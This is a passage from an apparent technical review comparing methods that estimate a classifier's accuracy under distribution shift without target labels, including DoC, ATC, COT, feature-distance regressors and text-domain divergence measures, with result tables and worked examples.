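| DoC, used directly | 5.8 | 7.2 | 47.4 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 47.4 |
| Proxy A-distance | 7.0 | 26.1 | 104.0 | 16.3 | 13.4 | 73.4 |
| Discriminator AUC | 5.6 | 13.3 | 83.6 | 14.5 | 11.8 | 72.3 |
| Fréchet distance | 4.4 | 12.6 | 66.1 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 69.1 |
| Simple MMD | 5.2 | 11.1 | 67.8 | 8.3 | 6.0 | 72.4 |
| Rotation test | 8.2 | 18.9 | 58.8 | 5.9 | 9.8 | 65.4 |
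| Difference of entropies | 3.9 | 9.6 | 53.7 | 14.6 | 18.6 | 37.1 |
| DoC, with regressor | 3.2 | 6.6 | 43.2 | 7.0 | 9.6 | 29.2 |

When fitted on the blur group, every distance again beat average confidence on the other corruptions and lost to it on natural shifts. However, some of the errors depended heavily on the choice of corruptions. On natural shifts, the error fell from 20.7 to 13.3 points for discriminator AUC and rose from 11.5 to 18.9 for the rotation test. A user without target labels could not have known which group to choose. DoC did worse with the blur group than with the noise group, and the regressor's advantage over using DoC directly shrank to 0.6 points.

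The results were different when the regressors learned from natural shifts and predicted accuracy on corruptions. The Fréchet distance then had errors of 5.6 and 4.5 points, while fitted DoC had errors of 7.0 and 9.6. These errors contradict a caption in the supplement that describes DoC as the best predictor for every target. DoC would have done better here without a regressor, probably because of the slope again. If accuracy falls further for each point of lost confidence on natural shifts than on corruptions, a line fitted on natural shifts will overestimate the drops on corruptions.

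It is less clear why the Fréchet distance carried over well from natural shifts to corruptions but not the other way round. One possibility is that the natural test sets scatter widely around roughly the same line that fits the corruptions. A line fitted to the natural test sets would average out much of that scatter and could work well on corruptions, but a line fitted to corruptions would still miss the individual natural test sets. If this is right, a better slope would not improve its predictions on natural shifts much, because the classifier can have quite different accuracies on two natural shifts at the same distance.

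These columns also rest on only six natural test sets, three of which come from ImageNet-V2. Each line has two parameters fitted on those six points, so the good result for the Fréchet distance could be partly luck.

Fitting on natural shifts also reduced error on ImageNet-A. DoC's error fell from 38.8 points with the noise group to 29.2, and the error of the difference of entropies fell from 52.4 to 37.1. The errors of the two discriminator-based measures fell from 110.9 and 94.0 points to 73.4 and 72.3, while those of the Fréchet distance and MMD fell by only a point or two. These last four measures were still far worse than average confidence.

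### Networks that have already seen corruptions

Synthetic shifts are less useful for a network that has trained on similar ones. In Guillory and colleagues' test, fitted DoC beat average confidence on natural shifts for 11 of the 12 networks. The exception was the network trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment, and the improvement was much smaller for the network trained with AugMix alone.

The average accuracy drops show how this training changes the relationship between the two kinds of shift:

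| Network | Drop on natural shifts | Drop on corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25 | 37 |
| DeepAugment | 22 | 26 |
| AugMix | 23 | 29 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 20 | 20 |

For an ordinary ResNet-50, the corruptions reduce accuracy about one and a half times as much as the natural shifts do, but for the network with both kinds of special training, the two reductions are the same. The training made the network much better at handling corruptions but only slightly better at handling natural shifts. A regressor fitted on its corruption results would therefore model how accuracy falls on the kind of images covered by the network's special training, unlike those in the natural test sets.

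Guillory and colleagues suggest a slightly different cause. They measured every distance from clean ImageNet images, but these networks had trained on a mixture of clean and altered ones, so the measured distances were probably wrong. Either way, anyone who wants to fit a regressor on synthetic shifts should check whether the classifier's training included them. A developer can check this easily, but a hospital that bought the network may not be able to.

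### A more flexible regressor

Guillory and colleagues also tried a more flexible regressor, replacing the straight line with a neural network with three layers of 512, 256 and 128 units. The results were almost the same, which suggests that the straight line wasn't the problem. The difference of entropies improved enough on corruptions to match DoC, but on natural shifts the confidence-based methods were still the only ones to beat average confidence, and DoC was still the best.

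This result is expected if the problem is the shifts used to fit the regressor. A flexible regressor can fit a curve in the corruption data more closely, but it still isn't trained on any natural shifts. Its input is also only one number per dataset, so it predicts the same accuracy for any two targets at the same distance.

For the same reason, the experiment does not test Deng and Zheng's best method, the neural regressor that took more than a distance as input. It therefore does not show whether the richer input would have worked on sketches and video frames. With the Fréchet distance alone, Guillory and colleagues got an MAE of 11.3 points, broadly in line with the RMSE of 8.6 that Deng and Zheng's linear regressor had on photographs.

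### How far the result reaches

The strongest part of the design is the comparison between new corruptions and natural shifts, which uses the same networks and the same fitted lines for both. It shows that a small error on held-out synthetic shifts does not guarantee a small error on natural ones. Proxy A-distance alone is enough to show this, since its error rose from 5.2 points on the new corruptions to 33.5 on the natural shifts.

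The design provides less evidence about synthetic shifts in general, because all the shifts used for fitting came from ImageNet-C, whose corruptions mostly degrade the image. None of them replaced backgrounds, which Deng and Zheng found important in combination with other transformations. A more varied meta-dataset might have given better regression lines.

The 72 predictions per method are also not independent, because all 12 networks were trained on ImageNet and half the natural test sets are versions of ImageNet-V2. A method that happens to suit ImageNet-V2 would benefit in 36 of its predictions. All the networks are convolutional and date from 2021 or earlier, so the exact errors should not be applied to current models.

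Some of the Fréchet distance's error may come from how it was computed. Guillory and colleagues used all available images and describe no correction for sample size. For the video frames, the source set had only 1,500 images (50 for each of the 30 shared classes), fewer than the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50. This makes the estimated distance too large, by more than for corruptions of the full validation set. A correction might have narrowed the gap between the Fréchet distance and average confidence, but it could not have helped on ImageNet-A, where the predicted drop was already far too small.

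### Later tests on natural shifts

Garg and colleagues tested DoC on four datasets from WILDS, a collection of shifts that occur in practice. They applied temperature scaling first and used DoC without a regressor. The image results below are for a DenseNet, and the text results are for DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model. All errors are MAEs in points.

| Dataset | What changes in the target | Average confidence | DoC | ATC |
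|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, satellite images | Later years, particular regions | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| RxRx1, microscope images of cells | New experimental batches | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Amazon, product reviews | New reviewers | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| CivilComments, online comments | Comments that mention particular groups | 11.0 | 11.0 | 7.1 |

DoC did reasonably well on three of the four datasets, but ATC beat it on all of them. DoC was no better than average confidence on CivilComments and worse on RxRx1. The large difference between these two methods on FMoW is also unreliable, because the error of average confidence varied greatly between training runs. With a ResNet-50, average confidence had an error of 5.0 points and DoC had an error of 3.5.

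Average confidence and DoC give similar results after temperature scaling because DoC predicts $a_S - \text{AC}_S + \text{AC}_T$. Temperature scaling brings the average confidence on the source, $\text{AC}_S$, close to the source accuracy, $a_S$, so these terms nearly cancel and leave the average confidence on the target, $\text{AC}_T$. DoC helps most when the network's confidence hasn't been corrected. Before temperature scaling, average confidence was off by 33.5 points on FMoW, while DoC was off by 5.9.

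Garg and colleagues' ImageNet results agree fairly well with the earlier ones, although the networks and the exact mix of test sets differed. On natural shifts, using a DenseNet before temperature scaling, they found an error of 8.1 points for DoC, close to the 7.2 that Guillory and colleagues reported for DoC without a regressor. Under the same conditions, ATC with negative entropy had an error of 2.1 points. This is well below the 5.0 points of DoC with a regressor, but the differences in networks and test sets prevent a direct comparison.

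They also tested whether a line fitted for DoC would work on new kinds of object. Their BREEDS datasets merge ImageNet's classes into broader ones, so a target can contain, say, breeds of dog that were missing from the source. They fitted the line on labeled images of familiar kinds, both corrupted and re-collected, then applied it to unfamiliar kinds with the same corruptions and re-collections. DoC's average error over four datasets fell from 25.3 points without the line to 13.2 with it. ATC, without any fitting, had an average error of 11.9 points and did better on three of the four.

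So fitting can help even when the new shift differs from the old ones, but an error of 13 points is still large. It is large for the same reason as with proxy A-distance. Garg and colleagues found a substantial gap between the lines for familiar and unfamiliar kinds of object. They tested only DoC this way, not the Fréchet distance, MMD or proxy A-distance, and the WILDS results do not involve feature-space distances either.

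Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024) note in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* that Deng and Zheng's method and DoC still needed testing on medical images. They do describe one encouraging result from Stacke and colleagues (2020), who compared how strongly a network's filters responded to tissue images from different sources and averaged the differences over all filters. The larger this distance was, the worse the network tended to perform. The correlation was strong, but it depended on the layer, the network, the dataset and the distance formula. The results for proxy A-distance show that even a strong correlation on natural shifts does not mean that a line fitted on other shifts will predict accuracy well.

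More recent work on medical images has improved the confidence-based methods instead. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) object in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that distance methods need source data for every new estimate, an additional regressor, or both. Their tool, MOVAL, corrects the confidence for each class separately, because networks trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones.

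In an invented example, a network labels 900 source X-rays healthy, with an average confidence of 98% and an accuracy of 94%. It labels another 100 pneumonia, with an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 80%. Overall, it is overconfident by 2.6 points. On a target where it makes both diagnoses equally often and is as accurate as before within each, average confidence is 84% and accuracy is 87%. DoC subtracts the 2.6 points and predicts 81.4%, which is less accurate than the uncorrected 84%. Correcting each diagnosis separately gives exactly 87%. MOVAL reportedly reduced estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks, but it still assumes that the correction for each class stays the same on the target.

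Researchers in this area have used large pre-trained models mainly to provide a second set of predictions to compare with the network's own. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, use CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to classify the same target images as the network under test. Their method, FRAP, rescales CLIP's probabilities to match the network's, combines the two sets of predictions with more weight on the more confident one, and measures how closely the network agrees with the result. Its average error was 6.53 points on a mixture of natural and synthetic shifts, compared with 6.72 for the best existing method, which also uses the network's confidence. The error was 7.32 when SigLIP, a similar model, replaced CLIP. The comparison included DoC but not regressors on feature distances. The networks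 under test were mostly DenseNets and ResNets, so the results do not show how well any of these methods would predict the accuracy of CLIP itself.

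## Do other dataset descriptions or other synthetic sets predict better?

The Fréchet distance can be a poor predictor of accuracy even when the shifts are synthetic. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on corrupted copies of the test images. Two of these copies were almost equally far from the source, at Fréchet distances of 223.4 and 224.0, but the network classified 61% of the images correctly in one and only 47% in the other. A regressor given only the distance must predict nearly the same accuracy for both, so it will be off by about 7 points or more on at least one. MMD had the same problem.

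Researchers have tried to fix this by describing the target in more detail, making sample sets that look more like it, and replacing the distance with a measure that depends on the classifier's predictions.

### More detailed descriptions

Sun, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Free Model Evaluation with Semi-Structured Dataset Representations*, keep the regressor but give it three kinds of information about the target's feature vectors:

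- A histogram for each feature, which records what share of the images falls into each range of values.
- The centers of the clusters that the vectors form, with as many clusters as there are classes.
- A sample of unusual images. The program picks one image at random, then repeatedly adds the image farthest from all those it has already picked.

The histograms capture differences that a mean and a covariance miss, such as whether a feature's values form two clumps or one bell curve. But each histogram covers only one feature, so they don't show how the features vary together. The cluster centers and the unusual images partly make up for this.

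The resulting description is very long. For CIFAR-10, it has 140 numbers per feature, from 30 bins, 10 centers and 100 images. For TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it has 650. A standard ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so the TinyImageNet description gives the regressor about 1.3 million inputs, but there were only 700 sample sets to fit it on. The centers and sampled images also have no natural order, so two runs on the same dataset could give the regressor different inputs.

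Sun and colleagues tested the description on corruptions they had not used for fitting and on new collections of real images. The new collections included 20 sets of photographs from Flickr, one for each year from 2001 to 2020, and five sets of digits from the stock-image site Shutterstock. The table gives the RMSE in accuracy points.

| Target | Sets | Fréchet distance | Fréchet distance, mean and variance | Confidence | Semi-structured description |
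|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, re-collected | 1 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10.1 | 30 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 1.54 | 1.28 |
| Flickr photographs | 20 | 7.66 | 7.63 | 7.41 | 7.02 |
| SVHN | 1 | 0.85 | 2.09 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Corrupted SVHN | 30 | 3.30 | 3.04 | 1.90 | 1.87 |
| Shutterstock digits | 5 | 11.91 | 11.79 | 11.04 | 9.52 |
| Corrupted TinyImageNet | 75 | 8.13 | 7.96 | 6.26 | 5.95 |

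The new description beat the Fréchet distance in every comparison, but the gains were mostly larger on corrupted data. It reduced the prediction error by 27% to 43% on the three corrupted collections, by 20% on the Shutterstock digits and by 8% on the Flickr photographs (13% with a VGG-16 network). Average confidence, a single number, did almost as well as the longer new description in several comparisons.

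The choice of target affected the prediction error much more than the choice of description did. For the same CIFAR-10 classifier, the error was 1.28 points on corrupted images and 7.02 on Flickr photographs. Sun and colleagues think the error was lower on the corrupted images because the sample sets are also synthetic and so resemble them, even though the transformations are different.

They also removed each part of the description in turn. For CIFAR-10, the error rose by 0.04 points without the histograms, 0.20 without the cluster centers and 0.11 without the unusual images. These differences come from synthetic validation sets, so they don't show which part helps on real photographs.

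### Counting images near each prototype

*A Bag-of-Prototypes Representation for Dataset-Level Applications* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) uses a much shorter description. The method groups the feature vectors of the training images into $K$ clusters, whose centers are called prototypes, and then assigns each target image to its nearest prototype. The description is a histogram of $K$ numbers, each the share of target images assigned to one prototype. The paper uses 80 or 100 prototypes for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

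A regressor can take the whole histogram as input. To get a single distance instead, Tu and colleagues compare the source histogram $p$ with the target histogram $q$ using the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

$$\text{JS}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i\log\frac{2p_i}{p_i+q_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K} q_i\log\frac{2q_i}{p_i+q_i},$$

which is zero when the histograms are identical.

In the earlier example with two features and two classes, suppose there are two prototypes, one at each class center. Half the source images are nearest to each. Moving the second feature, which the classifier ignores, leaves these shares unchanged, so the histogram distance is zero and accuracy stays at 97.7%. Moving the first feature by 2 changes the shares to 75% and 25%, and accuracy falls to 75.0%. The squared Fréchet distance was 4 in both cases, so the histogram is clearly better here. With more prototypes,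 some would probably differ in the second feature, and the histogram would change under the harmless shift too.

The histogram also changes with the class proportions. If the images themselves stay the same but the positive class grows from 50% to 76% of the target, the shares are again 75% and 25%. Accuracy is still 97.7%, but a regressor fitted only on balanced sample sets would predict about the same accuracy for this target as for the one on which accuracy is 75.0%.

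Tu and colleagues fitted a small neural network on CIFAR-10-C, the standard set of corrupted CIFAR-10 images. They tested it on two re-collected versions of CIFAR-10 and on 50 sets made with ten new corruptions. The errors below are RMSEs in points.

| Method | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | New corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 2.65 | 2.67 | 8.60 |
| DoC, with regressor | 0.49 | 0.26 | 5.75 |
| Fréchet distance, mean and covariance | 0.46 | 0.56 | 5.60 |
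| 80 prototypes | 0.22 | 0.12 | 4.55 |
| 100 prototypes | 0.19 | 0.12 | 3.68 |

The improvement on new corruptions is substantial, but the comparison may be unfair to the Fréchet regressor. The regressor is the neural version, which Deng and Zheng found needs many sample sets, and CIFAR-10-C contains only 95. A histogram of 80 numbers is probably easier to learn from when data are scarce.

The results on the two re-collected sets are less informative. For a classifier that is about 90% accurate, even a test set of 10,000 images gives a standard error of 0.3 points, so the difference between errors of 0.19 and 0.46 could easily be chance. These sets also have mild natural shifts, on which several methods do well.

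Tu and colleagues provide some evidence from larger natural shifts. They plotted the accuracy of one ImageNet network, Inception-V4, against the histogram distance, and ImageNet-Sketch and three versions of ImageNet-V2 fell on the same trend as the corruptions. This is encouraging because Guillory and colleagues' regressors, which used other distances, had failed to carry over from corruptions to natural shifts. But the plot covers only four natural sets and one network, and Tu and colleagues give no prediction errors for these sets and no equivalent plot for the Fréchet distance.

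They also tested a ResNet-101 trained on the photographs in DomainNet, which has six collections of different kinds of picture, including photographs, paintings and sketches. Across 35 other datasets, the rank correlation between distance and accuracy was 0.972 in absolute value, compared with 0.924 for ATC. However, only five of these datasets were separate DomainNet collections. The other 30 were altered copies of all six collections.

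The one direct comparison of the two distances is by Tu and colleagues, who used them to choose the best of 36 training sets for a given target rather than to predict the accuracy of a fixed classifier. With ResNet-34 features, the rank correlation with accuracy was −0.927 for the histogram distance and −0.926 for the Fréchet distance. The histogram distance's relationship with accuracy was more linear, with a Pearson correlation of −0.960 compared with −0.860, which would help a linear regressor.

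### Making sample sets that resemble the target

Even a perfect dataset description cannot help much if none of the sample sets resemble the target. Deng and Zheng used random transformations to make their meta-dataset diverse, hoping it would cover the test distributions. A customized meta-dataset uses the unlabeled target to choose the transformations. A program could make many altered copies of the labeled source images, measure each copy's distance from the target instead of from the source, and keep only the closest ones. If the target photographs are dark and blurry, it would keep dark and blurry copies. BBVA's *PerformancePredictor* does something similar for tables when it bases its simulated errors on the columns that have changed.

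An image generator could provide examples that no simple transformation can make. If the target consists of drawings, a developer can ask for drawings of each class and use the requested class as the label. But this label is wrong whenever the generator draws something else. The generator may also produce unusually clear examples, and a classifier's accuracy on these would be higher than its accuracy on the target.

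Sun and colleagues found a large gap between corrupted and real targets, which is a good reason to want more realistic sample sets. But they did not vary how closely the sample sets matched the real photographs, so their tests do not prove that more realistic sets would work.

The usual rules allow a developer to build the meta-dataset from the target, since the developer sees the inputs but not the labels, but the target is then no longer unseen as Deng and Zheng's test sets were. A good result shows that a developer can fit a new regressor for each target, not that an existing regressor works on the next one. A hospital could reasonably do this for its own X-rays, but it would have to repeat the work whenever the images changed. If the developer chose the transformations or the generator by looking at the true target accuracy, the test would use target labels.

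A sample set can also match the target's inputs perfectly and still have the wrong accuracy. In the two-feature example, accuracy on the target with clusters around 4 and 0 is 75.0% if the measurements moved but 93.6% if the population changed. A developer could reproduce the target's inputs by either shifting or reweighting the source examples, but couldn't tell from the unlabeled data which sample set has the right accuracy.

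### Matching predictions to the source classes

One way to choose between these answers is to assume that the class proportions have not changed. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, use this assumption to correct average confidence. Their method, confidence optimal transport (COT), needs no regressor or shifted sample sets. It matches the classifier's probabilities for each target image to one label from a list with the source data's class proportions.

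Suppose the source contains equal numbers of two classes, A and B, and the target has four images. The classifier predicts A for three of them, with confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, and B for the fourth, with a confidence of 0.90. Average confidence is 89%. But if two of the four images are really B, at least one prediction must be wrong, so accuracy is at most 75%. COT must assign two A labels and two B labels, so it has to give a B to one of the images that the classifier labeled A. It gives it to the image with a confidence of 0.80, because the classifier was least confident about that one.

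In general, let $c_i$ be the vector of class probabilities for image $i$, and let $y_j$ be a label written as a vector with a 1 for its class and 0 for the others. COT finds the matching $\pi$ with the lowest average cost, which is also the predicted error:

$$\hat{\epsilon}_{\text{COT}} = \min_{\pi}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|c_i - y_{\pi(i)}\|_\infty.$$

The cost is the largest difference between the two vectors in any one class. For the four images the costs are 0.05, 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10, so the predicted error is about 26% and the predicted accuracy 74%. Average confidence corresponds to matching every image to its own predicted class, which always has the lowest cost, so COT never predicts a higher accuracy than average confidence does.

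For the target with clusters around 4 and 0, average confidence gives an estimated accuracy of 93.6% if the classifier's probabilities are correct on the source, and COT gives 75.0%. COT has no more information than average confidence about whether the population or the measurements changed, so its advantage depends on how often class proportions stay constant.

Lu and colleagues also tested COTT, a version that counts how many costs exceed a threshold instead of averaging them. As in ATC, they set the threshold so that the estimated error on source data matches the true error. The table shows MAEs in points, with ATC using negative entropy.

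| Target | Average confidence | ATC | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted ImageNet | 10.34 | 3.41 | 3.24 | 1.42 |
| Natural shifts of ImageNet | 8.50 | 2.60 | 3.88 | 2.41 |
| Non-living things, new kinds | 31.37 | 16.56 | 17.80 | 10.46 |
| Camelyon17, tissue images | 9.44 | 7.73 | 7.27 | 5.71 |
| RxRx1, microscope images of cells | 5.21 | 6.86 | 3.25 | 5.82 |
| Amazon, product reviews | 2.62 | 1.54 | 2.43 | 2.01 |
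| CivilComments, online comments | 1.54 | 2.30 | 1.23 | 4.68 |

COTT did very well when the target contained new kinds of objects, but its advantage over ATC almost disappeared on the natural shifts of ImageNet. No method was best on all four WILDS datasets. Lu and colleagues attribute COTT's poor result on CivilComments to the difference in class proportions between source and target in WILDS. Part of COTT's large advantage on corrupted ImageNet comes from the choice of baseline, because ATC with ordinary confidence had an error of 1.59 points there, close to COTT's 1.42.

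They also deliberately changed the class proportions. A CIFAR-10 class that originally made up 10% of the target would typically make up between 6% and 14% after the change. On corrupted CIFAR-10, COTT's error rose from 1.70 to 4.00 points, worse than ATC's 3.13, while COT's rose only from 2.17 to 2.76. The change made little difference on most of the other datasets. A hospital that sees many more pneumonia cases than the source hospital did could face a much larger change.

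The comparison included confidence-based methods and one based on agreement between two networks, but no regressor on the Fréchet distance. Garg and colleagues' ATC, the nearest common reference point, usually outperformed the average-confidence method in these tests.

### How far apart are the predicted classes?

Xie and colleagues return to the feature space but don't compare the target with the source at all. They group the target images by predicted class and measure how far apart the groups are. If $m_j$ images belong to predicted class $j$, $\tilde{\mu}_j$ is their average feature vector, and $\bar{\mu}$ is the average over the whole target, the dispersion score for $k$ classes is

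$$S = \log\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j\|\tilde{\mu}_j - \bar{\mu}\|_2^2}{k-1}.$$

The method assumes that a classifier makes more mistakes when the classes overlap. It doesn't need the training images, but it needs labeled sample sets to fit the regressor that converts the score into an accuracy.

The next table applies the score to the two-feature example. The dispersion column gives the value before taking the logarithm, divided by the number of images.

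| Change from source to target | Dispersion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.07 | 97.7% |
| Second feature moves by 2 | 4.07 | 97.7% |
| Both features move by 1.41 | 3.43 | 86.0% |
| First feature moves by 2 | 2.61 | 75.0% |
| Classes move apart, to +4.12 and −4.12 | 17.0 | over 99.9% |
| Positive class grows from 50% to 76% | 2.97 | 97.7% |

The four shifts in the middle rows all have a squared Fréchet distance of 4, and dispersion ranks them correctly. But dispersion falls when the class proportions change, although accuracy does not. The last target has a lower dispersion score than a target on which the classifier makes six times as many mistakes.

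On real corruptions, the score's $R^2$, averaged over three networks, was 0.972 on CIFAR-10, 0.962 on CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and 0.970 on TinyImageNet, compared with 0.874, 0.864 and 0.847 for the Fréchet distance. The rank correlations were much closer, at about 0.99 for the score and 0.97 or 0.98 for the Fréchet distance. So the Fréchet distance also ordered the corruptions well, and much of the score's advantage comes from its more linear relationship with accuracy. A regressor that can fit a curve might close part of the gap in $R^2$.

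Xie and colleagues did test unbalanced classes, with a hundred times as many images in the most common class as in the rarest. They aimed to predict the classifier's accuracy on balanced data. With a ResNet-50 on corrupted CIFAR-10, the score still had an $R^2$ of 0.968, which fell to 0.748 without the weights $m_j$. But these figures measure how well one line fits a collection of similarly unbalanced targets. They don't show how well a regressor fitted on balanced sample sets works on an unbalanced target, as in the last row of the table.

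Another practical drawback is that the formula adds up the images instead of averaging over them, so a target with a tenth as many images gets a score about 2.3 lower even if nothing else differs. This did not matter in the main tests, where the corrupted sets all had 10,000 images. A user with a smaller target would have to match the size of the sample sets or divide by the number of images.

The main results all come from corruptions, and they measure how well a line fits rather than how accurately it predicts on new shifts. Proxy A-distance also correlated strongly with accuracy on natural shifts, but the regressor that used it failed there. The evidence for dispersion is therefore much stronger on corruptions than on natural shifts.

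### Discarding confidence far from the source

A distance can also help estimate accuracy without a regressor. In *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, Roschewitz and Glocker use it to decide which of the classifier's confidence scores to trust. They argue that confidence reflects how close an image is to the boundary between classes, but not whether the image resembles the training data.

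For each target image with feature vector $f_i$, they find the 25 nearest training images $n_i^{(1)}, \ldots, n_i^{(25)}$ and average the distances:

$$AD_i = \frac{1}{25}\sum_{k=1}^{25}\|f_i - n_i^{(k)}\|_2.$$

They set a distance limit that 99% of held-out source images stay within. ATC then counts an image as correct only if its confidence is above the usual threshold and its distance is below this limit. Suppose 80 of 100 target images pass the confidence threshold, but 12 of these are too far from the source. ATC alone would predict 80% accuracy, and the combined method would predict 68%.

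A refinement uses a separate distance limit for each predicted class, because some classes form tighter clusters than others. If a class has fewer than 20 source images to set its limit, the method uses the overall limit.

The check can only lower ATC's prediction. This helps when ATC overestimates accuracy, as it tends to on natural shifts, but makes an underestimate worse. The check also counts every distant image as an error, so it could reject many correct predictions on a target like Caltech, which is far from COCO but easy to classify. It rejects about 1% of images even on unshifted data, which can lower the prediction by up to about one percentage point.

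Unlike COT, the check does not require the target to have the same class proportions as the source, because it is applied to each image separately. A change in proportions can still affect the ATC part. If the classifier is overconfident about one class and that class becomes more common, ATC will overestimate accuracy, and the distance check will not detect the problem unless the images are also unusual.

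Roschewitz and Glocker tested the method on 13 tasks, with 18 to 259 networks for each. Only one task, CIFAR-10-C, consists entirely of synthetic corruptions. The others include drawings, satellite images, animals photographed by cameras in new places and tissue images from other hospitals. With a separate limit for each class, the method was significantly better than ATC alone on all but one task and reduced MAE by a median of 30%. It reduced MAE by a median of 27% compared with COT, and had the smallest error of all the methods compared on 10 of the 13 tasks.

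This is the broadest evidence on natural shifts for any of these methods, but it doesn't show that the check beats a regressor on the Fréchet distance or on a richer description. Roschewitz and Glocker left regressors out because they assumed no labeled, shifted data would be available for fitting. FRAP's 2026 comparison also left out regressors on feature distances.

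## Does it help to train the regressor on real domains?

Labeled, shifted text data for training a regressor is often easy to find. Customers attach star ratings to their reviews of books, cameras and groceries, so each product category is a labeled dataset with its own vocabulary and style. Language researchers call such a dataset a domain. With enough labeled domains, a regressor can learn from natural shifts instead of synthetic ones. Guillory and colleagues tried this with images but had only six natural test sets.

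### A separate line for each network

Elsahar and Gallé (2019), in *To Annotate or Not?*, tested the idea on two tasks. The first was classifying reviews as positive (4 or 5 stars) or negative (1 to 3 stars) in 23 domains: 21 sets of Amazon reviews, plus reviews from Yelp and IMDB. The second was part-of-speech tagging in eight domains, such as emails and blogs. They trained a network on each domain and tested it on all the others, which gave 506 source-target pairs for reviews and 56 for tagging.

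Each network gets its own regression line. To predict how much accuracy the books network loses on camera reviews, Elsahar and Gallé fit a line to that network's accuracy losses on the other 21 domains, then plug the shift measured for camera reviews into that line. A single line for all networks would have worked less well because the trend differed between source domains.

They compared six measures of shift:

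- PAD is the proxy A-distance from a discriminator that takes the text itself as input. They compute it as $1-2e$, half the value used so far.
- PAD* is the same distance, but the discriminator's input is the last hidden layer of the network under test. This layer should drop details that identify a domain but don't matter for the task, such as the "To:" line of an email.
- CONF is DoC, two years before Guillory and colleagues gave it that name.
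- CONF_CALIB is DoC after temperature scaling.
- RCA, or reverse classification accuracy, uses the network's predictions on the target as labels to train a second network, and tests both on held-out source data. If the first gets 90% right and the second 82%, RCA is 8 points.
- RCA* replaces the first network in this comparison with one trained on predicted labels for source data, because training on predicted labels costs some accuracy even without a shift.

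The table gives the MAE in accuracy points. The baseline predicts the network's average drop on the other labeled domains.

| Measure | Sentiment | Tagging | Sentiment, with added tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop (baseline) | 5.20 | 1.06 | 4.35 |
| RCA | 2.88 | 1.08 | 3.63 |
| RCA* | 2.92 | 1.05 | 3.67 |
| CONF | 2.85 | 0.89 | 2.88 |
| CONF_CALIB | 2.67 | 1.12 | 2.81 |
| PAD | 2.51 | 1.24 | 4.35 |
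| PAD* | 2.15 | 0.89 | 4.60 |
| All six together | 2.22 | 1.03 | 3.02 |

On sentiment, PAD* reduced the baseline's error by 59% and beat both confidence measures, the reverse of what happened on ImageNet's natural shifts. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because each test set has only 1,000 reviews. For a classifier that is 90% accurate, even a perfect prediction would differ from the measured accuracy by about 0.8 points on average. PAD* may have done better than PAD because it had more room to vary. In Elsahar and Gallé's plots, PAD runs from about 0.65 to its maximum of 1, and many pairs of domains are close to that maximum.

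The tagging results are much weaker. Elsahar and Gallé write that all their measures improve significantly on the baseline, but RCA, CONF_CALIB and PAD did worse than the baseline on tagging. The baseline was off by only about a point, which left little for any measure to predict, and each regression line was fit to only six data points.

The experiment also doesn't show how much the real domains helped, since it includes no regressor fitted on synthetic shifts. There may be fewer than 23 distinct domains, because Elsahar and Gallé's appendix lists both "books 00" and "books 01", which look like two samples from the same category.

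The last column of the table comes from a test designed to make the distances fail. Elsahar and Gallé added one tag to the start of every source review and a different tag to every target review. The tags have nothing to do with sentiment, but they make it trivial to tell the domains apart. PAD therefore had its maximum value for every target, so the regression could only predict the average drop, which gave it the same error as the baseline. PAD* failed too, though mainly in shallow networks. In deeper ones, the last layer seems to have discarded some of the information about the tag. The confidence measures hardly changed. Distances would have the same problem with data from a hospital that prints its name at the top of every report.

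### Word counts or network features?

Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Divergences*, compared 12 measures on about 130 pairs of domains. The tasks included sentiment, tagging and named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organizations in a text). The classifiers were versions of DistilBERT. They computed some measures from word frequencies and others from DistilBERT's features, then correlated each with the performance drop. The table shows a selection.

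| Measure | Input | Tagging | Named entities | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | Word frequencies | 0.407 | 0.484 | 0.709 |
| Rényi divergence | Word frequencies | 0.392 | 0.382 | 0.716 |
| Share of target vocabulary found in source | Words | −0.437 | −0.457 | −0.568 |
| Proxy A-distance | DistilBERT discriminator | 0.477 | 0.426 | 0.538 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | DistilBERT features | 0.402 | 0.221 | 0.543 |
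| MMD, rational quadratic kernel | DistilBERT features | 0.248 | 0.495 | 0.614 |
| Difference of covariances (CORAL) | DistilBERT features | 0.349 | 0.484 | 0.267 |
| Cosine distance | DistilBERT features | 0.018 | 0.223 | −0.012 |

No measure was best on all three tasks. Word frequencies, which need no neural network, did clearly better than DistilBERT's features on sentiment and about as well on the other two tasks. Kashyap and colleagues recommend the Jensen-Shannon divergence as a strong baseline and consider proxy A-distance reliable if there are enough examples to train its discriminator. The choice of kernel mattered as much as the choice of measure. Switching from the Gaussian to the rational quadratic kernel raised MMD's correlation from 0.221 to 0.495 on named entities but lowered it from 0.402 to 0.248 on tagging.

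It is hard to say how much of this is due to the representation. Kashyap and colleagues computed each measure from only one kind of input and used only one encoder, so the formula and the representation changed together. A fair test would apply the same formula to features from several networks.

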